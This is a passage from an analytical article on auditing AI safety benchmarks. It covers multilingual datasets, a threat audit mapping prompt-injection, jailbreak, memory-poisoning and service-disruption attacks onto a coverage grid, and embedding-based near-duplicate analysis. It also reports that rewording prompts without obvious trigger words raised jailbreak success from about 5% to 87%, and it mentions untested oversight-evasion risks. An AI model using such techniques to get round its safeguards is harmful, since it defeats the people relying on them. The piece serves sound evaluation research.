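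The figure of two unknown unknowns is much less reliable. One of the two used language models to write tests, and these revealed sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Röttger and colleagues' catalogue includes a dataset for sycophancy, so a new test for it would probably count as a known known. The group will always be small if risks stop counting as unknown unknowns once somebody finds them. The search may also have missed exploratory studies that found unexpected behaviour but were not described as benchmarks.

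The review's other counts depend less on how the coders interpret a risk.

| Practice | Benchmarks out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Acknowledge some uncertainty | 198 |
| Use a fixed set of test data | 186 |
| Score only or mainly by pass or fail | 166 |
| Test isolated single exchanges | 143 |
| Base definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 |
| State which risks they leave out | 72 |
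| Distinguish levels of severity | 36 |
| Justify those levels | 14 |

The 14 benchmarks that justify their severity levels rely on earlier research, industry standards or AI companies' usage policies. The other 22 rely on the researchers' own judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason. Without a justification, nobody can tell whether moving from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale represents as much extra harm as moving from 4 to 5.

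A benchmark can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. Yu and colleagues cite StrongREJECT as a benchmark that states its limits and reports 95% confidence intervals, but they list its severity scale among those based on their creators' own judgement.

Of the 198 benchmarks that acknowledge uncertainty, most do so through disclaimers. Those that take practical steps mainly check their graders, by letting several graders vote or by measuring how often they agree. A few run the test several times or vary the wording of prompts. These steps help show how much a score would change if someone repeated the test, but not how well the test represents real use. The benchmarks address that only by saying that their scope is limited. Only 72 benchmarks state which risks they leave out, so at least 126 acknowledge uncertainty without doing so (198 − 72).

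Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in real use, and adding a safety margin as engineers do. This makes sense for risks the benchmark omits. For the harms it includes, the failure rate could easily overstate the risk, because ordinary users send far fewer harmful requests than a benchmark does. The paper's own calculation of deployment risk, which weights failures by how often people make each kind of request, gives much lower rates.

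Their case study of another benchmark, AIR 2024, shows that problems can remain even when a benchmark has good coverage. Its creators drew their categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. They compared three earlier benchmarks with this list, and the most complete covered 71% of the categories at the list's third level of detail. They also compared their automatic grader's judgments with people's and found agreement with a kappa of 0.86. But AIR 2024 tests only single exchanges, and its creators report refusal rates such as 89% without a margin of error and don't say which risks the regulations and policies might leave out.

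### Reviews of multilingual testing

Reviews from 2026 look more closely at the datasets that go beyond English. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) analysed 43 studies and found datasets covering 111 languages. That total includes languages that appear in only one dataset, such as Burmese, whereas Chinese appears in 22. Almost 90% of the datasets include at least one of the languages with the most digital text and tools, while only 7.7% include any of those with virtually none.

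They also found that only 30% of the datasets are explicitly documented as containing attacks. Some of the rest may also contain attacks, so the figure partly reflects poor documentation. But an evaluator who wanted to test jailbreaks in Hindi would have to read the items in those datasets to find out whether any would help.

These figures come from a narrow search. Their Google Scholar query returned about 2,500 papers, but they stopped screening at the tenth page of results (about 100 papers, at ten a page) after two pages in a row had nothing relevant. They added others from Röttger and colleagues' review and an AI search tool. They say they omitted papers on a single language but report ten single-language datasets, so it is unclear exactly what qualified. A 2025 review by Yong and colleagues covered nearly 300 publications, but according to Krasnodębska and colleagues it extracted only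 basic facts such as languages and topics.

In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) coded a smaller set of benchmarks in more detail. They scored 37 benchmarks, 27 for safety and ten for general ability, as 0, 1 or 2 on up to nine features. Only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks focus on languages with few digital resources, compared with nine of the ten ability benchmarks. So researchers already know how to collect data in these languages, but have mostly done it for purposes other than testing safety.

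Mustafa and Wu describe translation from English as one problem. MultiJail consists of 315 English prompts translated into nine other languages, and 77% of the 1.91 million samples in PolyGuard's training data are machine translations. Translation can also change a test item. When SafetyBench's creators tried translating with ChatGPT, it refused to translate unsafe content and sometimes altered unsafe answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which reports on a joint testing exercise, notes that leaving English names in a translated prompt mixes languages and makes the test less effective.

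Even a perfect translation of an English safety dataset tests only the harms its writers thought of. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which presents a benchmark for South-East Asia, finds that existing multilingual benchmarks are mainly translations of English datasets and lack unsafe content rooted in local culture.

Mustafa and Wu also warn that averages can hide differences between languages. In one benchmark they cite, the same safety filter scored 78.89% on Singlish, a creole spoken in Singapore, and 2.32% on Tamil. But their scores suggest that benchmarks usually publish separate results for each language. Nineteen of the 27 safety benchmarks get full marks for this, and the seven that score zero each cover only one language. The more common fault, which they also point out, is publishing these results without analysing why they differ.

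Only seven of the 27 benchmarks derived their harm categories locally, while 12 applied a Western list unchanged. CultureGuard, for example, replaced American social security numbers with Indian identity numbers but kept the same kinds of harm. IndoSafety added seven categories specific to Indonesia, including regional separatism and misinterpretation of Pancasila, the national philosophy. The standard lists that Mustafa and Wu compared with IndoSafety had none of these categories.

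Eighteen of the 27 benchmarks make no allowance for dialects or for people mixing languages in one conversation. Only five systematically measure over-refusal, and one of those is in English only.

Mustafa and Wu tested how reliable their scores were. One of them scored all 37 benchmarks, and the other rescored 12 of them from prepared summaries of the evidence. Their scores matched exactly 51% of the time and were within one point 92% of the time, though on a scale of 0 to 2, only a 0 paired with a 2 differs by more than one point. Weighted kappa, which penalises larger disagreements more heavily, was 0.43.

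Agreement was much higher on local harm categories (kappa 0.71) than on whether data came from native speakers or on dialect coverage (0.21 each). The shortage of locally grounded harms is therefore the best supported of these findings. The reviewers later tightened the definitions of the features with the lowest agreement and applied them to all 37 benchmarks. This may have improved agreement, but the kappas were calculated before the change.

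Writing items locally costs more than translating them. One project paid professionals between $19 and $54 an hour to adapt prompts into 28 languages, and another needed more than 20 institutions to collect hate speech in 15 African languages. Using native speakers also doesn't guarantee a balanced dataset. AraSafe collected prompts from Arabic speakers in eight countries, but about two thirds of the contributors came from Egypt.

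Newer projects try to reduce these costs or build in local detail. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) uses 25 harm subcategories for each country, based on that country's institutions, online platforms and laws. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) expands a small set of harmful English prompts with templates and adapts them to local cultures, producing more than a million prompts in 44 languages. The paper reports that the adapted prompts exposed failures that direct translations missed. But the list of harms still begins in English, so the collection could miss a harm that exists only in one country.

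### Use, reuse and private tests

A review normally counts each dataset once, however many people use it. The five open datasets that model releases used most all date from 2020 or 2022, and none of them is among the 13 recent jailbreak datasets in SafetyPrompts. Adding a fourteenth jailbreak dataset would improve the count but might not change what developers test. Conversely, a gap in one widely used dataset could leave a harm untested in many models. Reviewers could weight each dataset by the number of releases that use it, but the result would then depend on which releases they chose.

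Reusing test items also inflates dataset counts. If five new datasets all sample the same collection of English insults, a review will count five more datasets on insults even though they add few new test items. The new datasets may also have the same gaps as the old collection. Of the 59 datasets from 2024 in SafetyPrompts, 34 took some or all of their items from older datasets, compared with ten of the 43 from 2023. Röttger and colleagues see this increase as a possible sign that the field is maturing.

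Finally, reviews can't count private test sets. Of the 16 releases with safety results in 2024, 11 used undisclosed data, so a developer could have thousands of Tamil prompts that no review would find. A review can show that a harm is missing from public datasets, but not that developers never test for it. Outside evaluators who rely on public data still lack prompts for that harm, even if developers have them.

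## Audits that map benchmarks onto a list of threats

An audit starts with a list of threats, rather than with datasets as a review does, and looks for a benchmark that tests each threat. It can therefore reveal threats that no dataset covers. In May 2026, Iyer and colleagues released such an audit for attacks on language models. Their employer sells security products and may benefit from reports of gaps, but others can check the result because the benchmarks are public and the team released its data.

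### From 932 papers to 507 attack types

The team had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro list every named attack on deployed models in each of 932 papers from the Promptfoo LLM Security Database. They excluded attacks that tamper with a model's training. Gemini found 6,366 mentions in 863 of the papers.

After merging the many duplicate mentions, the team had 2,521 distinct attacks, which it sorted into 507 types. The team used Gemini to sort about 95% of the attacks and simple name matching for the rest. Only 401 of the types contain an attack from the papers. The researchers added the other 106 from the wider security literature and their own reasoning, as placeholders for attacks that may turn up later.

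The database doesn't publish its selection criteria, so Iyer and colleagues compared their collection with the references of an independent survey. Only eight of the 26 relevant attack papers cited in the survey were in the collection. But the list of types included every technique from the 18 missing papers, because papers in the collection cite them. The list of types is therefore probably more complete than the collection of papers.

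### Inconsistent attack names

The most frequently mentioned attack is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the automated method published with AdvBench. It appears under 29 names in 376 papers, and AutoDAN, another automated method, appears under 11 names in 259 papers. Anyone counting names would record these two attacks as 40. An evaluator who searched a benchmark's documentation for only one name might wrongly conclude that the benchmark omits the attack.

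Merging names can also combine techniques that should stay separate. The team wrote more than 50 sets of merging rules by hand, partly to keep specific attacks like GCG from being merged into general terms such as "gradient-based". Sixty of the types still contain ten or more different techniques each, and one, for subtly altered images, contains 126. A benchmark that tested only one of those 126 would count as testing the type.

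### The grid of targets and techniques

The audit sorts attack types by the attacker's goal and how the attack works. The goals come from the STRIDE checklist, whose letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering (altering something without permission), repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have).

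Iyer and colleagues use four of the six STRIDE threat categories. They map tampering to harmful output, which they call "safety and alignment bypass", elevation of privilege to the hijacking of systems and tools, information disclosure to data theft, and denial of service to service disruption. They leave out spoofing and repudiation, which they consider irrelevant to attacks on a model in use. Leaving out spoofing is debatable for agents that exchange messages, since an attacker could pose as one agent to give orders to another.

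An attack counts as harmful output if it succeeds when the model writes something, and as hijacking if it succeeds when the model does something, such as running code or calling a tool. Getting the model to write an insulting letter to a customer is harmful output, and getting it to send the letter is hijacking. This rule doesn't settle cases like the furniture shop's leaked address, where the assistant took an action but the stranger wanted data.

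The six techniques differ in the defence that would stop them.

| Technique | What would stop it |
|---|---|
| Instructional | A model that always gives the right instructions priority |
| Persuasion | Safety training that withstands social manipulation |
| Obfuscation | A model that correctly reads disguised or encoded text |
| Cross-modal | Safety measures that work equally well for text, images and sound |
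| Indirect injection | A model that separates outside data from its operator's and user's instructions |
| Model internals | Protections built into the model's architecture |

### How reliable the sorting is

Security experts reviewed 200 of Gemini's classifications and accepted 184, or 92.0%. Of the 16 errors, 12 put an attack in the right category but under the wrong type. But the result depends heavily on the reviewer's standards. According to an appendix, one expert accepted 92% of Gemini's choices and the other 72%, mainly because the stricter expert wanted more specific types.

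The two experts separately classified 115 attacks and chose the same type for 70.4% of them (kappa 0.70). They chose the same grid cell for 86.1% (kappa 0.84), and the audit depends more on cells than on exact types. They agreed least on information disclosure, choosing different cells for six of 15 attacks.

To see what Gemini had missed, an expert read 13 of the papers and found 85 attacks described in enough detail to count. Gemini had extracted 76 of them, a recall of 89.4%. The nine it missed were all lesser-known, so the list probably undercounts such attacks.

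The researchers produced the coverage result by reading the documentation and matching benchmarks to cells. None of these figures tests that matching, and the researchers report no agreement figure for it.

### What the benchmarks cover

Iyer and colleagues first mapped HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. They counted a cell as fully covered if a benchmark had at least five attack methods or a dedicated set of tests for it, and as partly covered if the benchmark had one to four methods. The table combines their counts of attack types with their coverage results. H stands for HarmBench, I for InjecAgent and A for AgentDojo.

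| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 78 (H, partly) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H, partly) | 0 | 13 |
| Hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Data theft | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The three benchmarks cover at most six of the 24 cells, or 25%. Without the two cells that HarmBench covers only partly, the total falls to four. The researchers found no tests for service disruption or model internals. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT didn't cover any additional cells.

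### Why 25% and 80% are both correct

The six covered cells contain 409 of the 507 attack types (78 + 108 + 125 + 53 + 45 + 0), or about 80%. The 25% figure weights every cell equally, whereas the 80% figure weights each cell by the number of attack types it contains.

The two differ because attack types are spread very unevenly. Suppose the library tester knows 100 tricks for getting the assistant to give away endings. Eighty work on crime novels, and the other 20 on three other genres. If she tests only crime novels, she covers 25% of the genres but 80% of the tricks.

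Cell-weighted coverage shows how many distinct kinds of threat have any test, which helps people decide what to build next. Type-weighted coverage shows how closely benchmarks follow published research. Iyer and colleagues prefer the cell-weighted figure because a cell with few types may simply be understudied. That is a good reason not to treat the number of types as a measure of danger. But researchers may also study some attacks more because criminals use them more, and the audit has no data on real attacks to settle this.

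The type-weighted figure also overstates how many types the benchmarks test, because it counts every type in a covered cell. HarmBench's four cells contain 364 types, but the audit lists only 20 HarmBench methods across them (two more than its stated total of 18). If each method matches one type, HarmBench directly tests about 5% of the types in those cells.

Other reasonable ways of counting give other results.

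| What counts | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All cells | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| All cells, full coverage only | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| Cells with at least one attack type | 5 of 19 | 26% |
| Cells outside the model internals column | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Attack types in covered cells | 409 of 507 | 81% |
| Attack types in fully covered cells | 278 of 507 | 55% |

Coverage also depends on how the grid is divided. With only the four targets and no techniques, it would be three out of four, or 75%. Splitting rows or columns can raise the percentage, although Iyer and colleagues say it can only lower it. For example, if they split harmful output into two kinds of harm and HarmBench tested both with the same techniques, coverage would rise to ten of 30 cells, or 33%. The empty service disruption row is a more reliable finding because it would stay empty however they grouped the techniques.

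### Checking the claims against the tables

Iyer and colleagues' table puts InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells, so the paper's claim that the three main benchmarks have "zero overlapping cells" is true only of HarmBench compared with the other two. The paper also says that no benchmark cross-checks another's area, but InjecAgent and AgentDojo could be used to check each other.

AgentDojo and InjecAgent are not fully independent. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls InjecAgent "close in spirit" and follows its method of pairing user tasks with attackers' goals. AgentDojo's 629 cases come from only 97 tasks and 27 goals, and InjecAgent's 1,054 come from 17 user cases and 62 attacker cases. A covered cell may therefore contain much less variety than the number of cases suggests.

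One of the cells they share, data theft by indirect injection, contains no attack types in the audit's own list. Such attacks do exist, since 544 of InjecAgent's 1,054 cases test this combination. The researchers attribute the empty cell to a gap in their collection of papers, but more likely the list puts these attacks under hijacking, because they usually make an agent use a tool. Whether a cell is empty or full can therefore depend on how the auditors sorted attacks.

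The audit also found that harmful output fell from 92% to 74% of distinct attacks between late 2023 and early 2026, while hijacking rose from 5% to 16%. Iyer and colleagues suggest the gap in testing may be widening because no benchmark covers the growing categories of hijacking and data theft. But their table shows that InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover both, though only for indirect injection.

The audit's claim about service disruption needs the most qualification. The audit lists correct answers among the measurements that a service disruption benchmark needs, and says that none of the six benchmarks has any of these measurements. But AgentDojo records how often an agent still completes the user's task correctly while under attack, which Debenedetti and colleagues say can be read as robustness to denial of service. Most models they tested lost 10 to 25 percentage points on this measure.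 AgentDojo therefore has at least one of the listed measurements, although it doesn't track computing costs.

*BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026), a dedicated benchmark that also predates the audit, tested nine models with ordinary-looking requests that produce excessively long replies. The audit cites it as evidence of an attack but doesn't include it among the benchmarks. The audit's finding therefore holds for the six benchmarks it examined, with the qualification about AgentDojo, but not for all public testing.

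Other surveys support a weaker version of the claim. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) finds few benchmarks for such attacks and calls existing work fragmented. *AgentAtlas* (2026) finds that none of the 15 agent benchmarks it examines uses efficiency as a main score.

### Whether every cell deserves equal weight

Cell-weighted coverage gives equal weight to a threat that could shut down a hospital's assistant and one that hardly anyone could carry out. No single set of weights would suit every operator. If a chatbot has no tools or private data and its operator doesn't worry about computing costs, only harmful output matters, and the benchmarks cover four of the six cells in that category (67%). They cover none of the cells that matter to an operator worried mainly about its computing bill.

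*LLM in the Middle* (2025), which also applies STRIDE to language models, adjusts severity scores to the setting. It scores the risk of wasted tokens as more severe when the attacker needs no special privileges than when the attacker needs extensive ones. An operator could likewise weight cells based on who can reach its system. The result would be more useful to that operator but harder to compare with anyone else's.

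Some attacks in the model internals column, like Zhang and Sun's alteration of a model's internal workings, are beyond ordinary users of an online chatbot, so a benchmark for such a product shouldn't be penalized for omitting them. But these attacks are realistic for a model that anyone can download, and a test that only sends prompts would miss them.

Iyer and colleagues say that prompt-level tests can't cover this column because it requires access to the model's workings. But they also say that only six of the 507 types require such access or physical hardware, which would mean that at least 27 of the column's 33 types need neither. For example, one published attack adds text to a query so that the software choosing between a cheap and an expensive model picks the expensive one. A prompt benchmark could include this attack if it ran against the whole system and recorded which model answered.

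Researchers already use the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench for attacks that need access, but these benchmarks lack a standard way to run the attacks.

### Gaps inside covered cells

Other lists of threats expose gaps that this grid can't show. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers by which of seven layers of an agent system they concern and how long an attack takes to work. Chu reports that no benchmark in the survey tests attacks that carry over from one session to another. For example, a document might plant false information in an agent's memory that affects an unrelated task weeks later. This attack would probably count as hijacking by indirect injection on Iyer and colleagues' grid, where that category is fully covered.

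Chu coded all the papers alone, so nobody has measured how far another coder would agree. The survey also says that no benchmark tests attacks hidden in a model's training data or weights, but elsewhere it describes BackdoorLLM as a benchmark for such attacks. The finding about sessions has better support. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) counts 25 papers that measure agents' weaknesses. Fourteen test attacks through tool responses and nine through the user's request, but only one tests attacks through stored memory and none through messages between agents.

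Even when a threat list is detailed, a benchmark may test only a small part of each category. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports that its own benchmark includes at least one attack from 11 of 25 OWASP threat categories and partly covers three more. It warns that the benchmark may omit other attack variants in the categories it covers. More benchmark developers could publish a table of their coverage so that auditors don't have to work it out from documentation.

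Lists of threats are incomplete too. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. The highest-scoring framework, from OWASP, gave at least moderate guidance on 65.3% of the threats, and MITRE ATLAS did so for 52.8%. A benchmark that covered everything in OWASP's framework could still miss about a third of the threats.

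### Audits against legal lists

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk to society. A Code of Practice gives more detail. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) took 13 capabilities and nine propensities from the Code. A capability is something a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack, and a propensity is something it tends to do, such as state falsehoods as facts.

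The team had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark which of these 22 features each of 194,955 questions from six benchmarks tested. They first compared its labels with experts' labels on 597 questions, and agreement (kappa) was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

One audit found 104,640 benchmark questions about stating falsehoods, but only 31 about offensive cyber capabilities and 17 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research.

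These figures are weak evidence about benchmarks designed for safety, because MMLU, a collection of exam questions, supplied 59% of the total. Prandi and colleagues focused on benchmarks that five large developers commonly reported, and argue that these show what the public can use to judge compliance. Their selection doesn't follow this rule closely. They left out SecureBio, a biosecurity evaluation for which OpenAI and Anthropic both reported results, and included Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions that none of the five had reported.

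The result also depends on how auditors translate a legal category into features a benchmark can test. To estimate coverage of the Code's four systemic risks, Prandi and colleagues added up the questions for every feature they considered relevant.

| Systemic risk | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 1.7% |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% |
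| Loss of control | 0.4% |

Nearly all of the 88.2% comes from questions about falsehoods and bias. Many of these are ordinary exam questions, which the audit counted because a wrong answer is a false statement. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, directly test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. If only those questions count, harmful manipulation is about as poorly covered as loss of control.

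The two audits also count different things. Iyer and colleagues count attack methods, and treat cells with five methods and 50 methods as equally full. Prandi and colleagues count questions, which lets one very large benchmark dominate. To offset this, they also average each feature's share across the six benchmarks. This raises the share for the tendency to use capabilities harmfully from 0.95% to 12.35%, because nearly all the questions about it come from Humanity's Last Exam. In both audits, changing the weighting changes the percentages, but a zero stays at zero unless auditors add benchmarks or change how they classify them.

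Adding safety benchmarks changes the legal audit considerably. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) found public benchmarks for all four systemic risks and used 1,188 items from 19 of them. Because the legal categories are broad, they linked each benchmark to specific harms and then those harms to the four risks. They say that coverage is uneven and that experts could reasonably disagree with their mapping.

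They also put the results on a public dashboard and surveyed 21 people who tried it. Twenty said they understood what a score meant, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. Readers could easily misread an audit too, by taking a covered legal category as proof that a model complies with the law.

### Turning an empty cell into a benchmark

Iyer and colleagues show how a designer could start to fill a gap, using service disruption by instructional techniques as their example. This cell has 13 attack types, based on 37 attacks in 25 papers. The designer first groups the types by the damage they do, such as exhausting computing power or making answers worse. The designer then collects published results for each group and works out what a tester would have needed to measure to notice the attack.

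In one of these results, five requests a minute reduced a service to 1% of its normal capacity. To detect this, a test would need to record how many requests the service could handle. Covering the other attacks as well would mean measuring the number of tokens and the response time compared with normal use, the cost, the share of correct answers, and the service's capacity under attack. The test's designer must also state how many requests the attacker can send and how much computing power the defender has, since a small service will fail sooner than a large one.

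This is only an outline. The published results in the example cover three of the 13 types, and the team wrote no test items. They also don't say how much extra cost or delay should count as a failure. That threshold is hard to set because someone who asks for a long list may really want one.

BenchOverflow shows one way to make such a judgement easier. Feiglin and colleagues ran ordinary requests from a public collection of conversations alongside their test prompts, with the same limit of 5,000 tokens per reply. They compared how often replies to each set passed 1,000 tokens, passed 3,000 tokens or reached the limit. The comparison shows how far the test prompts push a model's replies beyond their usual length, but an operator would still have to decide how much excess to accept.

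## Comparisons of the wording of test prompts

Counts and audits both rely on someone's choice of categories, and two datasets that list the same category can contain very different prompts. Researchers can also use software to compare the wording of thousands of prompts directly, even when the datasets' category lists don't match, and to find near-duplicates.

### From prompts to a map

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of typically several hundred numbers. Its developers train it to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. "Who killed the vicar?" and "Who murdered the vicar?" should get nearly the same vector, while "When does the library close?" should get a very different one.

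Researchers often measure likeness by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors:

*cosine similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)*

The dot product u · v is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching numbers, and |u| is the length of u. If the vectors had only two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, and (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have a similarity of zero.

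To plot the vectors, researchers reduce them from several hundred dimensions to two. A common method, UMAP, finds each prompt's nearest neighbours and then places the prompts on a flat map so that neighbours stay close together.

The k-means algorithm then sorts the points into groups. The researcher chooses the number of groups, k, and the algorithm starts with k provisional centres. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

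Suppose five libraries each contribute 1,000 test questions, and one of the resulting groups is about poisonings. Four of the libraries have around 200 questions each in that group, but the library in Leeds has only four. This suggests a gap in the Leeds dataset, and finding it didn't require an agreed list of crimes.

### The silhouette score

K-means always returns as many groups as the researcher asked for, even if the points are evenly scattered. The silhouette score measures how distinct the groups are. For one prompt, a is the average distance to the other prompts in its group, and b is the average distance to the prompts in the nearest other group:

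*s = (b − a) ÷ max(a, b)*

The denominator is the larger of the two distances. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.6, the score is (0.6 − 0.3) ÷ 0.6 = 0.5. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.3, the score is −0.5, which means the prompt is closer to another group than to its own. A score near zero means the prompt is on the border between groups. The score for the whole map is the average of all the prompts' scores.

A high score shows that the points form separate clumps, but the clumps may not correspond to harms. If half of the library questions were in verse, k-means might produce one group of verse and one of prose, each containing every kind of crime.

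### Five datasets on one map

*Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) maps prompts from Aegis 2.0, AILuminate, BeaverTails, WildGuardMix and GretelAI, a dataset from the synthetic-data company Gretel. Two of the four researchers had a stake in the comparison, because Ghosh had worked on Aegis 2.0 and Dziri on WildGuardMix.

The team tried two embedding models, two ways of reducing the vectors and two measures of distance. They chose MiniLM (a small embedding model), UMAP and straight-line distance. This combination had one of the highest silhouette scores, 0.470, and was the fastest of those with similar scores. A prompt with that score is about 1.9 times as far from the nearest other group as from its own. The paper also gives scores of 0.455 and 0.472 for six groups, both within its stated margin of 0.024.

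The silhouette score was highest with six groups. The elbow method, which identifies the point after which extra groups improve the fit only slightly, suggested five. The researchers chose six partly because they expected a higher number based on the categories in Aegis 2.0.

To name the groups, Bennion and colleagues gave GPT-4 four prompts from each, along with the Aegis 2.0 category list. They report the names as hate, suicide and self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy, and criminal planning. On the map, GretelAI's prompts concentrate on privacy and WildGuardMix's on self-harm. They recommend that developers test with several datasets and pay particular attention to underrepresented harms.

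### What else could explain the groups

Prompt length may explain part of this result. The median prompt has between 55 and 136 characters in Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and AILuminate, but over 700 in GretelAI and WildGuardMix, the two datasets that stand out on the map. Embedding models like MiniLM usually average over a whole text, so a ten-word harmful question inside 150 words of story contributes only about 6% of the average, and the resulting vector may reflect the story more than the harmful question.

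Length alone can't explain the groups, because GretelAI and WildGuardMix both have long prompts but concentrate in different groups. The two datasets may also differ in style, since WildGuardMix includes jailbreaks and GretelAI's prompts are synthetic. Bennion and colleagues acknowledge that differences in length may reflect how the datasets' creators collected their data. A stronger test would be to check whether the same groups appear among prompts of similar length.

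The group names are also uncertain because GPT-4 chose them after seeing only four prompts from each group. The researchers planned for at least 8,175 prompts, or about 1,360 per group. If 30% of a group concerned some other harm, a random sample of four would include none of those prompts about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). The researchers ran the labelling several times and got consistent names, but this doesn't show whether the four prompts were typical.

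The paper lists only five names for its six groups. One harm may have been split across two groups, which would fit the elbow method's result of five. But the paper also mentions a region for controlled substances, so "controlled substances" may be the missing name.

Their sample-size calculation appears to contain an error. They used this formula:

*n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² ÷ d²*

They set d, the size of the difference they wanted to detect, at 0.5. They accepted a 15% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real difference, which gives z values of about 1.44 and 0.84. The result is 2 × 2.28² ÷ 0.25, or about 42 prompts per group, but they report 109. The error is probably harmless, because a larger sample than necessary doesn't weaken the study. A bigger problem is that the formula is for comparing two averages, while the researchers wanted to know how many prompts from each dataset fall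 into each group.

### What a sparse region can show

Empty space on the map is weak evidence of a gap. Bennion and colleagues acknowledge that reducing vectors to two dimensions loses information and that UMAP can distort distances. They also used a setting that packs neighbouring points tightly, which widens the space between groups. The evidence is stronger where one dataset has many prompts on a topic and another has few, as with the Leeds library's four prompts about poisoning.

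A crowded region of the map doesn't prove good coverage either. "Tell me who killed the vicar" and "Don't tell me who killed the vicar" would probably be close together, although only one tests the assistant's rule. The map also doesn't show severity, or any harm from an agent's actions rather than from the wording of a prompt.

Because the map is built from prompts, it can't show a harm that is absent from all five datasets. Iyer and colleagues' threat grid, by contrast, includes a cell for service disruption even though no benchmark covers it. Researchers could find missing harms by adding outside material, such as prompts from real users, and looking for items that are far from every test prompt. They could measure those distances between the original vectors to avoid UMAP's distortions.

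### Near-duplicates in AdvBench and HarmBench

The same vectors can show how repetitive a dataset is. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared every pair of items within AdvBench and within the 200 standard requests in HarmBench. They counted an item as duplicated if its cosine similarity to at least one other item reached a chosen threshold. Both work at Labelbox, which sells data for training and testing AI and may therefore benefit from evidence that free datasets are poor.

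The table shows their results for AdvBench's 520 items. The figure for 0.90 comes from *The AI safety illusion* (Golchin, 2026), a summary on the company's website.

| Similarity threshold | Share of AdvBench items with a near-duplicate |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | About 89% |
| 0.90 | Over 70% |
| 0.95 | Over 45% |
| 0.99 | Over 11% |

When the researchers kept one item from each set of near-duplicates at the 0.90 threshold, AdvBench shrank from 520 items to 207, while HarmBench still had all 200. Even at 0.85, only 16% of HarmBench's items had a near-duplicate, so near-duplication is mainly a problem in AdvBench.

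No threshold is correct for every purpose. "Who killed the vicar?" and "Who killed the butler?" may be about different novels and still have very similar vectors. Golchin and Wetter ran the same test on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and found that only about 6% of a sample the size of AdvBench was duplicated at 0.85. The difference in format exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because safety requests are often a single sentence that begins with a stock phrase, while a maths problem usually has several sentences with its own names and numbers. But format is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 6% and 89%.

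Near-duplicates make a score look more precise than it is. If a model fails on 5% of 520 independent items, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way. With 207 independent items, it is about three. Near-duplicates also give some harms extra weight. If 20 of the library tester's 100 questions were about one novel, that novel would count for a fifth of her score.

Golchin and Wetter argue that repeated requests make models look safer than they are. That is true only if models handle the repeated requests better than the others, and a model that fails on a repeated request would look less safe. They tested models on the reduced set of 207 items but not on all 520, so their results don't show whether the duplicates raise or lower the score.

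Duplicates also occur across datasets. Golchin and Wetter found that 25 of the 313 items in StrongREJECT came directly from AdvBench, so an evaluator who used both would ask those questions twice.

### Obvious trigger words

Golchin and Wetter also listed the 40 most common words, word pairs and three-word phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench combined. Many were openly negative, such as "steal", or signalled bad intentions in context, such as "without getting caught". They call these triggering cues, and argue that people with bad intentions rarely write so openly because doing so makes a refusal more likely.

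If that is right, a model could do well on these datasets by reacting to certain words rather than recognising the harm. A library assistant that refused every question containing "murderer" would pass many of the tester's items, but it might still answer someone who asked which character the police arrest in the last chapter.

The word lists can't prove this, because they show which phrases are common but not what share of items contain one, and the researchers didn't compare the lists with a collection of real attacks. Some people may well ask for harmful things in plain terms, and a dataset needs requests like theirs too.

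Golchin and Wetter reworded the test prompts without the trigger words, and the average attack success rate on AdvBench rose from 5.38% to 86.79%, according to ZDNet Korea's report on the paper's first version, from February 2026. The revised paper gives 3.86% and 87.54% across ten models.

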